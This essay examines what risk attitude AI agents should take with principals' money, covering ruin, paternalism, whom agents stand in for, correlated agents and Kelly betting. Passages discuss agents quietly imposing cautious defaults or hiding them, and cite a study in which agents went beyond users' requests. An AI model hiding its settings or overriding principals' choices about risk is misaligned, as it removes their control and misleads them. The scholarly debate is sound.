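A principal who loses money can complain that the agent took too much risk, while one who makes only a small profit can complain that it took too little. Buchak's default treats the complaint about a loss as more serious, and Thoma objects that Buchak's 2017 paper doesn't elaborate on why.

Buchak explains the asymmetry in the paper by arguing that a chooser always owes some justification when another option would have turned out better, and owes a stronger one when the person has ended up badly off. For example, someone in intense pain from the heat will not be satisfied to hear that it would have worked on a spasm. But this explanation nearly restates the asymmetry, and in 2019 Buchak admitted she did not know why it exists.

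Thoma describes a later argument from an unpublished 2021 paper by Buchak. In this argument, choosing between gambles resembles dividing benefits among different people, because the choice decides how well each of the chooser's possible future selves will fare. If fairness gives priority to whoever is worst off, a chooser should give priority to the possible future self who would fare worst. Buchak (2026) was still developing this connection in a conference talk in July.

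The argument has some force in the case of ruin, because the future self who has lost everything gets nothing from the profits that a luckier self would have made. But Thoma points out that it needs a further step to explain why fairness among possible futures requires caution when a person's attitude to risk is unknown, but not when the person is known to like risk. Buchak's 2017 paper suggests that people are allowed to gamble with their own futures because they themselves will bear the result. That is plausible, but it makes the default depend on consent as well as fairness.

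### Losses and missed gains

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak considers the harm of exposing people to losses but overlooks the harm of depriving them of gains. They describe a financial planner who is more cautious than the client. The client is less likely to lose money, but also less likely to earn high returns. Future income has the same kind of value as past income, so the client has grounds for complaint. Anyone who treats the loss as much more important is already assuming strong risk aversion, which is what the argument was supposed to justify. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that a developer who prefers to forgo gains for users rather than expose them to losses may be acting on the developer's own attitude to risk.

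The objection is strong for ordinary losses. Suppose a cautious agent turns 100 into 105 when a bolder one would have reached 125. The principal has missed out on 20, and it is hard to see why that should matter far less than falling from 100 to 80. With logarithmic utility, the fall is only about 28% worse.

Unlike a missed gain, ruin takes away the chance to correct the agent. A principal who finds the agent too timid can tell it to take more risk next month, and might still gain the 125 later. Once a principal has lost everything, the agent has nothing left to invest, and every later opportunity that needed money is lost too. An agent therefore has a reason to treat ruin as worse than an equally large missed gain, even if its principal is fairly relaxed about risk.

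The reply is weaker when the missed opportunity will not come again. Suppose a tenant has 100 and will be evicted unless they reach 200 within the ten bets. An agent that locks away 50 and stakes 20% of the rest on each bet has about a 7.5% chance of reaching 200 in time. An agent that stakes everything on the first bet has a 60% chance, and can stop if it wins. The cautious agent guarantees the tenant at least 55, but the tenant would very probably be evicted.

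In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht defends some risk-seeking on behalf of others and finds it easier to justify when every option is bad. The chooser has to offer a justification that the affected person could accept however the gamble turned out. As Thoma describes Hecht's argument, the chooser can do this when the gamble gives the person a chance of reaching the minimum they are entitled to for a decent life. The tenant could lose the bet and still agree that it had been their best hope. Julian Jonker, whom Thoma also cites, argues instead that a person's vulnerability gives the chooser especially strong reasons for caution when the person's attitude to risk is unknown.

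The better advice probably depends on whether the person is above or below the minimum. Someone just above it could lose a great deal from a bad bet, while someone already below it may have little left to protect. An agent that knew about the eviction could count it as ruin and take the bet, but one that saw only the account would protect the money and probably leave the tenant homeless.

### How much risk remains to be chosen

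Agreement that ruin is bad supports a limit on extreme losses, at least for principals who are not already facing ruin. It gives much less guidance about what an agent should do within that limit. Suppose a principal would be ruined if their bankroll of 100 fell below 50, but could tolerate any smaller loss. All three agents in the table protect this principal from ruin over the ten bets.

| Agent that never risks the first 50 | Average after ten bets | Median | Worst case |
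|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stakes 20% of whatever it holds above 50 | 124 | 111 | 55 |
| Stakes everything it holds above 50 | 360 | 50 | 50 |

The agent that bets its whole surplus finishes with exactly 50 in 99.4% of cases. Many principals would be furious with it, but it hasn't ruined those for whom 50 is enough. An objection to its strategy has to appeal to some other preference, such as a dislike of losing half one's money, and people differ more about that than about ruin.

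People may also agree less about ruin once someone puts a number on it, because how large a loss would ruin them depends on their circumstances. A developer who sets the same limit for every user is relying on a much more specific claim than the one nearly everyone accepts.

A dislike of ordinary losses is also a poor guide for an agent that makes many decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse to play once but be more willing to play a hundred times. A hundred flips earn $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of losing money. An agent that refused each flip because its principal disliked losing $750 could cost that principal a good deal of money.

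The hundred flips are attractive only to someone who can afford to play all of them. A principal with $3,000 has a one-in-sixteen chance of losing it all on the first four. An agent could sensibly accept the flips for a richer principal but, for this one, refuse them or look for a way to play for smaller stakes.

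## Whether a cautious default is paternalistic

A cautious agent can cost its principal a good deal even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose someone with relative risk aversion (γ) of 0.5 gives an agent the bankroll of 100 for the ten bets. If they placed the bets themselves, they would stake about 38% of what they held each time. They would have a 37% chance of finishing with less than 50, but they would value the gamble as much as a sure 148. If the agent locks away 50 and stakes 20% of the rest, they value the result as much as a sure 120. The agent's caution therefore costs them the equivalent of 28. They may never notice, because the agent will probably report a profit. For someone with γ = 1, the same caution costs only about 6.

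People who call such a default paternalistic care about who decides, as well as about the money. Adults normally decide for themselves how much to risk for their own ends, such as when they leave a safe job or put their savings into shares. An agent that plays safe without telling them makes that decision for them. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, not because it is best in itself. On that view, even a principal who would have chosen the same strategy could object to not being asked.

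### From patients' values to their attitudes to risk

Medical ethics has a well-developed version of this complaint. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) imagines a doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has. One is mostly harmless, and the other is severe and disabling. A treatment cures the severe disease but has unpleasant side effects for everyone who takes it. Withholding it is riskier, because the patient may end up with no symptoms or with terrible ones.

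It is widely agreed that the patient's values should determine how bad the side effects and symptoms would be. Makins argues that the usual reasons for this also apply to the patient's attitude to risk. One reason is autonomy. A doctor who has to choose for a patient can still respect them by trying to make the choice they would have made, which depends partly on their attitude to risk. The other is the patient's well-being. Some philosophers think well-being consists in getting what one prefers, while others think people's preferences are merely good evidence of what benefits them. Either way, people have preferences about the risks they run as well as about how things turn out, and Makins sees no reason to treat the two differently.

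One difficulty is that people don't always approve of their own attitudes to risk. Makins describes a habitual risk-taker who wishes they were more careful, and a timid person who regrets never taking the risks that some benefits require. It would be odd for a doctor to adopt either person's attitude. Makins therefore concludes that doctors should defer to the attitude a patient endorses on reflection, and maintains this position in *Defending deference* (2023), a reply to critics.

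Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, accepts part of this. If a patient is cautious and glad to be cautious, respect for autonomy may well support deferring to them. It is less clear that respect for autonomy supports treating a bold patient cautiously because they wish they were more cautious. An AI agent could easily face the second case. For example, its principal's records might show years of long-shot bets and a message telling a friend they want to stop. The message is some evidence for caution, but people say such things without meaning them, and most principals will have left no such message. A developer who relies on what users would endorse "on reflection" may end up relying on its own idea of what a sensible person would want.

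The comparison with medicine has another limit. *Deference to patients’ risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) points out that the law and the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, require doctors to share decisions with patients and get their consent before treating them. A doctor who misjudges a patient's attitude to risk will usually offer the wrong treatment, and the patient can refuse it. An agent that trades overnight may act on a similar mistake before its principal has a chance to object.

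### Whether people value their attitudes to risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a cautious person loses anything they value when their financial adviser secretly makes a bet that could wipe out their retirement savings. The bet pays off, and the person ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If they care only about the money, they have lost nothing, but if they also dislike having their savings put at risk, the adviser has deprived them of something despite the gain.

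In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma argues that the case for deferring to people's risk attitudes depends largely on whether they value safety or risk in itself. If they do, overriding their attitude gives them something they do not want, just as ordering them the wrong meal would, and all the usual arguments for respecting their values apply.

Buchak instead holds that an attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing the things one values. If so, the case for deference is weaker, because someone choosing on another person's behalf can serve all of that person's ends while pursuing them differently. Thoma compares this to a shopper's habit of always taking the one on the left when two lettuces are equally good. Someone shopping for them does them no wrong by taking the one on the right. Makins similarly compares it to the habit of writing a list of pros and cons before deciding, which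 a doctor doesn't have to do on a patient's behalf.

Attitudes to risk may still matter more than a trivial habit does. Thoma suggests that they could be part of a person's character, or resemble a resolution about how to weigh good and bad chances. But it isn't obvious that anyone has to act on another person's resolutions. Makins argues instead that people can want others to follow their attitude to risk, even if the attitude is not itself a desire. This works for people who do want that, but some may be happy for an expert to follow a different attitude.

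The dispute matters less for ruin than for ordinary losses. Someone who would lose their home if the agent failed has a reason to avoid failure whatever their attitude to risk, because the outcome would be so bad. An agent that protects the home respects their values about outcomes, which both sides accept it should do. But an agent that gives up a likely profit to avoid a small, recoverable loss may be applying an attitude to risk that the principal doesn't share. The charge of paternalism is therefore stronger against general caution than against a narrow rule about ruin, provided the agent is right about what would ruin this principal.

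### When the principal has said nothing

A developer who sets a cautious default could be acting paternalistically even if the principal never expressed a view about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and does so only because it believes this will be good for them. The second condition can be met without going against anyone's stated wishes, because a person who doesn't know what is being done to them has not consented to it.

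It is harder to say whether the agent interferes with anything. The encyclopedia gives the example of a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it for the child's benefit. This doesn't seem to restrict the child's liberty, since the child had no legal claim to the money. A principal does own the bankroll, but has asked the agent to make decisions with it. If the principal knows roughly how the agent will behave and can change that behavior, a cautious choice seems to fall within what they asked for. If the developer hides how the agent behaves, the principal loses the chance to take the decision back. Withholding information that someone has a right to is one of the encyclopedia's clear cases of interference.

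The charge of paternalism applies equally to bold defaults. A developer who has every agent stake 38% because growth is good for people has also replaced its users' decisions with its own. The objection is a reason to find out what the principal wants, and it supports taking more risk only for principals who would want that.

Finding out how much risk a principal would accept can be difficult. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people write instructions for an AI agent that will choose between lotteries for them, and warns that principals may be unable to put their preferences fully into words. Others may prefer to decide as they go. Participants in the study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) could write standing rules for an agent, but for most rules they chose to have it ask them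 each time. They then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. People like these may say nothing about risk because they expect the agent to ask when it comes up. But if they approve most of its proposals, asking may not protect them much from an agent that proposes too much risk.

### The reply that some default is unavoidable

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, argued that any way of presenting options makes some of them more likely to be chosen. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. Similarly, an agent that has to act must take some amount of risk, so developers who never think about risk still give their users a default. That default can depend on the model they build on. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 was close to risk-neutral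 in its choices between gambles, while Claude Opus 5 was more cautious.

This reply shows that a developer cannot be blamed for having a default, but it doesn't justify any particular one. A cafeteria manager could put fruit at eye level because it is healthy, or crisps because they are profitable, and having to put something there doesn't justify either choice. Developers may also be tempted to choose a default that serves their own interests. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to be entitled to compensation for losses than for missed gains. A cautious default could therefore protect a developer from lawsuits while costing its users money. A company that earns a fee on every trade might prefer a bolder default.

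Luc Bovens, a philosopher whose work Thoma discusses, argues that people who choose for others may reasonably be more cautious than those others would be, because the choosers will feel responsible if things go badly. This is understandable in a doctor or a parent, but Thoma notes that someone who takes their own feelings into account is no longer choosing purely on behalf of the other person. That point applies even more strongly to a company worried about its reputation.

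Caution that serves only the developer is not strictly paternalistic, because it isn't meant to help the user, but that hardly makes it better. One way to catch bad reasons is to ask whether users would still accept the default if they knew why the developer had chosen it. The encyclopedia suggests a similar test, on which a nudge limits someone's autonomy if they would reject its influence once they knew about it. Users would probably accept an agent keeping half their money back because most people cannot afford to lose everything, but they might not accept it if the reason were that customers who lose money sue the developer.

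### Visible, hidden and fixed settings

Mill's best-known example about paternalism is a person about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop them only long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, and let them cross if they do. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to keep them off the bridge even when they know.

A cautious default can work like the soft paternalist's warning. Suppose an agent tells its principal at the start that it will never bet the last 50 unless they say otherwise, and lets them change this in one step. The default delays a dangerous bet until the principal understands the danger and chooses the bet anyway. If the principal then asks the agent to bet everything, it does. There is little to object to except a few seconds' inconvenience for bold users. But people tend to keep defaults, so some who would benefit from changing this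 one may never do so.

A developer can tell users only that the agent keeps 50 back, add that this is meant to protect them, or also say that it expects most people to leave the setting alone. The encyclopedia distinguishes similar levels of openness and cites a study of end-of-life care in which telling people that a default had been chosen because it usually works did not weaken its effect. If that holds for agents, a developer can explain its default without making it much less effective.

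If the cautious default is hidden, the principal does not know that there is a decision to make. The agent may avoid a risky option without telling them that the option exists. A bold principal cannot correct the default, and a cautious one may take more risk elsewhere because they believe the agent is already taking plenty. Hiding the default is objectionable even if it suits most people, because disclosing it would protect cautious principals just as well.

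A limit that nobody can change is hard paternalism if the developer imposes it on informed adults for their own good. How objectionable it is depends partly on what it corrects. Someone who wants their savings to grow steadily but asks the agent to stake everything on each bet has misunderstood how to get what they want. Someone who knows that ten such bets have a 0.6% chance of paying 102,400, and wants that chance, hasn't made that mistake. In the encyclopedia's terms, correcting people's means is weak paternalism and overriding their ends is strong paternalism. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, similarly distinguishes judging people mistaken by a standard from their own outlook from judging them by an outside one. A limit that blocks the second person's bet relies on the developer's view of what is worth wanting.

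Developers may still refuse to help. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. If a user can open another account or place the bet by hand, the refusal only makes the bet less convenient. This defence would be weaker if most trading depended on a few companies' agents.

Some AI products already combine changeable defaults with fixed limits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override most of the company's guidelines for model behavior, but only within platform-wide rules. A similar arrangement for risk would let each user change how cautious the agent is, with fixed limits for matters such as harm to other people.

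### Whose decision it is

All of this assumes that the user is entitled to choose the level of risk. Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. For example, an airline is not being paternalistic toward its passengers when it decides how much fuel to carry.

Thoma calls the question of whom an artificial agent stands in for the "moral proxy problem". The agent might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a developer or regulator. The answer affects how much risk the agent should take, even when the odds and stakes are the same.

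In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team is certain to save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a developer might have to set one policy for a hundred such independent choices. Always choosing the certain rescue then looks unreasonable, because it saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

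The same thing happens when a self-driving car must choose between a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might reasonably avoid the risk of killing two. But over 100,000 such choices, always avoiding that risk would lead to about 300 deaths instead of 200.

A developer that judges the default by its total results across all users escapes the charge of paternalism, because it is making its own decision. But it can no longer defend much caution in individual choices, because risk-neutral choices almost certainly produce a better total. Saying that the developer sets policy for everyone is therefore not enough to defend a cautious default for every user against the charge of paternalism.

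Thoma sees drawbacks in both views. If agents stand in for their users, the total result may be worse than necessary. If they stand in for developers, companies gain control over decisions that millions of individuals used to make. Thoma suggests in an article for the London School of Economics that the right answer may differ from one use to another.

There is a strong case for treating an agent that invests its user's own money as the user's proxy. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and letting each person decide avoids forcing one view on all of them. Thoma also considers it unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from the developer's point of view. Robinhood holds its customers responsible for every trade their agents make, so it would have difficulty defending those trades on the grounds that the agents were pursuing the best total across all its accounts.

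### A million users

Suppose each of a million users gives an agent $100, and every agent stakes all of it on a single bet with a 60% chance of doubling it. If the bets are independent, the users' total wealth will almost certainly rise by very close to 20%, from $100 million to about $120 million. About 600,000 users will have $200, and about 400,000 will have nothing.

This policy carries hardly any risk for a developer who looks only at the total across users, but each user has a 40% chance of losing everything. Someone with γ = 0.5 values the bet as much as a sure 72, so if all users are like that, they would all rather have kept the original 100.

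This is an important difference from the rescue example. Suppose one person is trapped at the first accident and three at the second, and someone is equally likely to be any of the four. Always choosing the certain rescue gives them a 25% chance of survival, and always attempting the uncertain one gives them 37.5%. Since they will either live or die, no attitude to risk makes the lower chance better. The policy that saves more people on average is therefore also better for each potential victim before anyone knows where they will be. Only the rescue centre has to accept more risk, whereas in the betting example the users do.

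The betting policy also treats every unit of money as equally valuable, which Thoma's argument doesn't require. Thoma argues that a developer should be risk-neutral about whatever is actually valuable. Losing the rent money usually harms someone more than winning the same amount helps them. At these odds, the policy does more good than harm only if losing 100 is, on average, less than 1.5 times as bad as gaining 100 is good.

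If the benefit of money grows with its square root, staking everything lowers the users' total benefit by about 15%, so a developer who wanted to maximise that total would reject the policy. The developer would instead have each agent stake about 38%, which raises total wealth by about 8% and leaves the losers with about 62% of what they started with. Considering many users together can therefore support a good deal of caution about money. But it rules out what Thoma calls pure risk aversion, which is caution beyond what the falling value of extra money can explain.

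If the users agreed in advance to divide the 120 million in winnings equally, each would receive about 120, and even very cautious people should accept the gamble. A single company that divided its own money among a million agents would be in much the same position. But separate users do not normally share their profits, and an agent cannot take money from one customer's account to compensate another.

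### When the bets are correlated

The near-certain gain depends on the bets being independent. If all million agents buy the same share, they may in effect be making a single bet. The average total is still 120 million, but there is now a 60% chance that everyone doubles their money and a 40% chance that everyone loses it. Each user faces the same odds as before, but the developer can no longer rely on the winners to outnumber the losers.

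Even a weak correlation between the bets makes a large difference. If the results of any two accounts have a correlation of 0.1, the total has roughly a one-in-four chance of falling. Adding more users barely reduces this chance, because the risk comes from what the accounts have in common. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a few companies' models may come to make decisions that millions of different people used to make, and point to sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading.

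Cautious agents can fail together too. If a million of them sell automatically after a 30% loss, each to protect its own user, their sales may push the price down further, triggering more sales and deepening the users' losses.

Correlation gives developers and regulators a non-paternalistic reason to set fixed limits. When one person's setting affects others, a limit can protect those others, and people willing to gamble with their own money may have no right to add to a crash. Users might also agree to such a limit for their own sake. Thoma discusses a similar case in which each owner of a self-driving car would choose a selfish setting if free to choose, although all would prefer that everyone had a more considerate one.

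A limit of this kind would have to depend on how much the agents' investments overlap. A user who puts all their savings into an obscure stock that no other agent holds adds almost nothing to the shared danger, while a million users who each put a tenth of their savings into the same company could add a great deal.

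## How growth-optimal betting works

A developer would be less open to the charge of paternalism if the default followed from arithmetic rather than from a view about how much risk is good for people. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) offered a rule that seems to fit. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the bookmakers hear them, though with some errors. If the teams are evenly matched and the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler faces the same bets as the agent with the bankroll of 100. Kelly recommended maximising the expected logarithm of the bankroll because of what happens when someone bets repeatedly and reinvests the proceeds, and wrote that the reason had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

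### Why the logarithm matters

Suppose the agent stakes a fraction f of its bankroll in every round. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If f is 20%, a win followed by a loss takes 100 to 120 and then to 96, while a loss followed by a win takes it to 80 and then to 96. The order makes no difference. After W wins and L losses, the agent has

100 × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

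Over many rounds, the share of wins settles close to 60%, so the bankroll grows in each round by a factor close to (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The growth rate g is the average logarithm of the factor by which one round multiplies the bankroll. When g is small, it is roughly the percentage growth per round.

The growth rate g can be negative even when every bet is profitable on average. An agent that stakes 50% earns an average of 10% a round, but its g is about −0.034, so its bankroll tends to shrink by about 3% a round. Six wins and four losses, the most likely result of ten bets, would leave it with about 71% of its starting bankroll.

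To find the best stake, consider raising f by a tiny amount d. This adds about d/(1 + f) to the first logarithm and takes about d/(1 − f) from the second. The agent should keep raising the stake until the two effects, weighted by their probabilities, are equal:

0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f).

Multiplying out gives 0.6 − 0.6f = 0.4 + 0.4f, so f = 0.2. At that stake, g is 0.0201, so the bankroll grows about 2% a round and doubles roughly every 34 rounds.

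### Other odds

Now suppose a winning bet pays b for every unit staked, the chance of winning is p, and the chance of losing the stake is q = 1 − p. The same steps give the general Kelly formula:

f = (bp − q)/b.

The numerator is the bet's edge, which is its average profit per unit staked. The agent may stake very different amounts on bets with the same edge. An even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning has an edge of 0.2, and the agent stakes 20%. A bet that pays three to one and wins 30% of the time has the same edge, but the agent stakes only about 7%. A bet that pays a third of the stake and wins 90% of the time also has an edge of 0.2, and the agent stakes 60%.

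The formula can also be written as f = p − q/b, so the stake is always smaller than the chance of winning. A Kelly agent, like anyone with logarithmic utility, therefore never stakes everything on a bet of this kind if it could lose. But it can stake nearly everything. With a 99% chance of doubling its money, the agent would stake 98% of its bankroll and have a 1% chance of losing that stake, which most principals would call ruin. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, name very large bets as the main disadvantage of the Kelly rule.

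Without an edge, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the agent doesn't bet. Repeatedly staking any fraction of the bankroll on a fair coin shrinks the bankroll over time. At a 20% stake, for example, one win and one loss together cost the agent 4% of its bankroll.

Bets that lose money on average can still increase growth if they offset other risks. Kelly found that when a gambler can bet on several outcomes of the same event, the gambler's money may grow fastest if some such bets are included. Insurance works in a similar way. Suppose an agent has 100 and faces a 5% chance of losing 90. The expected loss is 4.5, but an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth would pay a premium of up to about 10.9 to avoid the risk.

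### The classical theorems and their conditions

Kelly showed that a gambler who uses this rule will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction on the same bets. The result holds only if the game never ends and the gambler reinvests his profits. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest average return. An agent is in much the same position if its principal withdraws any profit each week and renews the same small budget.

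Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) extended the comparison to rivals who change their stakes as they go. Unless a rival's strategy approaches Kelly's in the long run, the rival's bankroll falls toward zero as a fraction of the Kelly bettor's. Breiman also proved that Kelly betting reaches a sufficiently distant goal in the shortest expected time. These proofs assume that the bettor can repeat the same favourable game indefinitely, that the results are independent, and that money is infinitely divisible.

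Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives an approximation for the time needed to reach a goal. By this approximation, an agent that stakes 20% of its bankroll on each of the example bets takes about 114 rounds to turn 100 into 1,000, and one that stakes 10% takes about 153.

A Kelly bettor can take a very long time to pull ahead. After ten of the example bets, an agent that stakes 20% has only a 63% chance of being ahead of one that stakes 10%. The chance rises to about 70% after 100 bets and 94% after 1,000. When the edge is smaller, the wait is much longer. If a coin comes up heads 51% of the time, Thorp's figures imply that after 10,000 flips a Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much.

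Some of the rule's advantages don't depend on a long run. In the ten-bet example, no other fixed stake gives a higher median than Kelly's 122. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, proved that after any number of rounds, the average ratio of a rival's bankroll to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1. This holds even for the agent that stakes everything, although its average after ten bets is much higher. That agent has money only if all ten bets win, which happens 0.6% of the time. The Kelly agent also gets its best possible result then, so the first agent has only about 165 times as much, and the average ratio is exactly 1. The theorem's appeal depends partly on the principal's utility function, because it will appeal more to a principal who cares about proportional differences than to one who wants the highest average.

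Kelly betting can also be the best strategy in a contest that lasts a single round. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 2011; first published 1980) considers two investors who start with equal sums and each want to finish with at least as much as the other. The best strategy is to exchange the money, in a fair gamble, for an amount equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the original sum, and then invest the result as Kelly would. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) extended this to contests with many rounds and to other ways of scoring them.

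The opening gamble is essential when the only aim is to finish ahead. Without it, a rival who stakes 21% on one of the example bets will beat the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. But an agent looking after someone's money could hardly justify a gamble with a 10% chance of leaving less than a fifth of the bankroll. Most principals also probably don't care whether they finish ahead of somebody else. This theorem is therefore a weaker argument for a Kelly default than the results about growth.

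### How far the bankroll can fall

A Kelly agent may lose a lot of money before its bankroll grows in the long run. With the example bets, an agent that starts with 100 has a one-half probability of falling to 50 at some point. To see why, let B be its bankroll, and suppose it stops betting if B falls to 50. The average value of 1/B stays at 1/100 from one round to the next, because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. In the runs where the agent never stops, B grows without limit and 1/B shrinks towards zero, so the runs that reach 50 must account for the whole average. If their probability is P, then P × 1/50 = 1/100, which gives P = 1/2.

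This calculation is exact only if the bets are small enough for the bankroll to land on 50. With a 20% stake, the bankroll can jump past 50, which lowers the chance to a little over 45%. Within ten bets, the Kelly agent's bankroll has about a 15% chance of falling to 50 or below at some point, although in most of those cases it ends above 50.

An agent that stakes half as much is far safer. At a 10% stake, the quantity that stays almost constant on average is 1/B³, so the chance of ever falling to 50 is about (1/2)³, or one in eight. For any fraction c of the Kelly stake below 2, Thorp gives a general approximation, which treats betting as a continuous process. The chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting bankroll is

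x^(2/c − 1).

With full Kelly, this gives a one-in-ten chance of losing 90% at some point. With half Kelly, the chance is one in a thousand.

Thorp reports that most of the cautious people who use the full Kelly rule find large losses uncomfortably frequent. A principal who can wait for the bankroll to recover may be able to tolerate such losses. But if falling below 50 would mean missing the rent, later growth would come too late, and the Kelly formula does not account for this.

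### Small bankrolls, deadlines and debts

Kelly betting never reduces the bankroll to exactly zero because the agent stakes less as it loses. If there is a minimum stake, the agent can't keep reducing its bets. Suppose it starts with 100, stakes 20% each time, and can't bet less than 10. After four straight losses it has about 41, and 20% of that is about 8, so it must either stop or bet more than the Kelly rule allows. If it carries on until it has 10, its next bet could leave it with nothing. Thorp notes that the chance of ruin is negligible when the minimum stake is small compared with the starting bankroll, but many agents will start with small budgets.

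The long-run theorems also offer little guidance when an agent has only a few bets or a single decision to make. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. For the tenant who must double 100 within ten bets to avoid eviction, an agent that always stakes 20% of its money has about a 28% chance of succeeding, while one that stakes everything on the first bet has a 60% chance. The best possible chance is about 73%, according to a formula in Breiman's paper. To reach it, the agent must adjust each stake to how much money it has and how many bets remain.

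Losses larger than the principal's own money are more dangerous still. If a bet gains b per unit with probability p and loses a per unit with probability q, the Kelly fraction is (bp − aq)/(ab). Suppose an agent manages 100 for its principal, and a share will rise by 50% with probability 0.8 and otherwise fall by 50%. The formula gives 120%, so the agent borrows 20 and buys shares worth 120. If the share falls by half, the agent still has 40 after repaying the loan. But if the company unexpectedly collapses and the shares become worthless, the principal loses all 100 and owes another 20.

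Such positions can be large. From rough historical estimates, Thorp calculated that a Kelly investor should hold 222% of their wealth in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or 622% in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. In October 1987, the index fell 23% in a single day. The same fall in Berkshire would have cost the Berkshire investor 143% of their wealth. Thorp advised against borrowing so much because the calculation assumes that prices move smoothly and that the investor can adjust after every small change.

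### When the agent overestimates its edge

So far the agent has known the true chance of winning. Suppose it believes the chance is 0.7 when it is really 0.6. The formula then gives a stake of 0.7 − 0.3 = 40%, and the agent expects its bankroll to grow by more than 8% a round. Its true growth rate is

0.6 ln 1.4 + 0.4 ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002.

Suppose an agent starts with 100 units and stakes 40% of its bankroll each round on an even-money bet that it has a 60% chance of winning. After 100 rounds, with 60 wins and 40 losses, it would have about 78 units. The average bankroll across all possible runs would be about 220,000 units, because a few very lucky runs would win enormous sums. If the agent kept betting this way, its average bankroll would keep growing, but it would almost certainly lose nearly everything.

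A simple approximation shows how the damage grows. For small stakes, ln(1 + f) is roughly f − f²/2, and ln(1 − f) is roughly −f − f²/2. The growth rate in the example is then about

0.2f − f²/2.

This is a parabola that peaks at the Kelly stake of 20% and returns to zero at twice that, 40%. At c times the Kelly stake, growth is c(2 − c) times its maximum. Betting either half or one and a half times the Kelly stake therefore reduces growth by a quarter.

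| Stake | Fraction of Kelly | Growth per round | Chance of ever falling to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 79% |
| 40% | 2 | −0.2% | 100% |

The growth figures come from the exact formula, and the last column uses Thorp's approximation. Staking slightly too much or slightly too little reduces growth by about the same amount, but staking too much exposes the principal to much larger losses. If the error is large, an agent that stakes too little at worst fails to grow its principal's money, while one that stakes more than twice the Kelly amount will eventually lose almost all of it.

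An agent can overbet even if it judges each bet correctly on its own. Suppose it places two of the example bets at once and thinks they are independent. The Kelly stake is then about 19% on each. If both bets depend on the same event, the agent has staked 38% on one outcome, and its growth falls to about 0.1% a round. Two trades in different companies could be linked in this way if both companies rely on the same customer.

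### How far to shrink the stake

Fractional Kelly means staking a fixed fraction, such as half, of what the formula gives. Practitioners like it because, as the table shows, half Kelly keeps three-quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the bankroll from one in two to about one in eight. Thorp says most people strongly prefer this tradeoff.

Half Kelly also protects against an overestimated edge. If the true edge is half what the agent believes, full Kelly produces no growth, while half Kelly is the stake that maximizes growth. If the agent's estimate is correct, half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth. Thorp thinks overestimates are more likely than underestimates in the stock market. A strategy that worked on past data may have done so by luck, and if it really works, other investors will copy it until the profit shrinks.

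Uncertainty alone is not a reason to shrink the stake. An agent that thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7 should use the average, 0.6, and stake the usual 20%, because the expected growth rate is linear in the probability. In simulations from the blog post *Why fractional Kelly?*, uncertainty also had little effect on the best stake unless it was extreme. If the aim is growth, the case for shrinking the stake depends on the agent's estimate being too high. An agent that wants to avoid large losses has a reason to shrink its stake even if its estimates are perfect.

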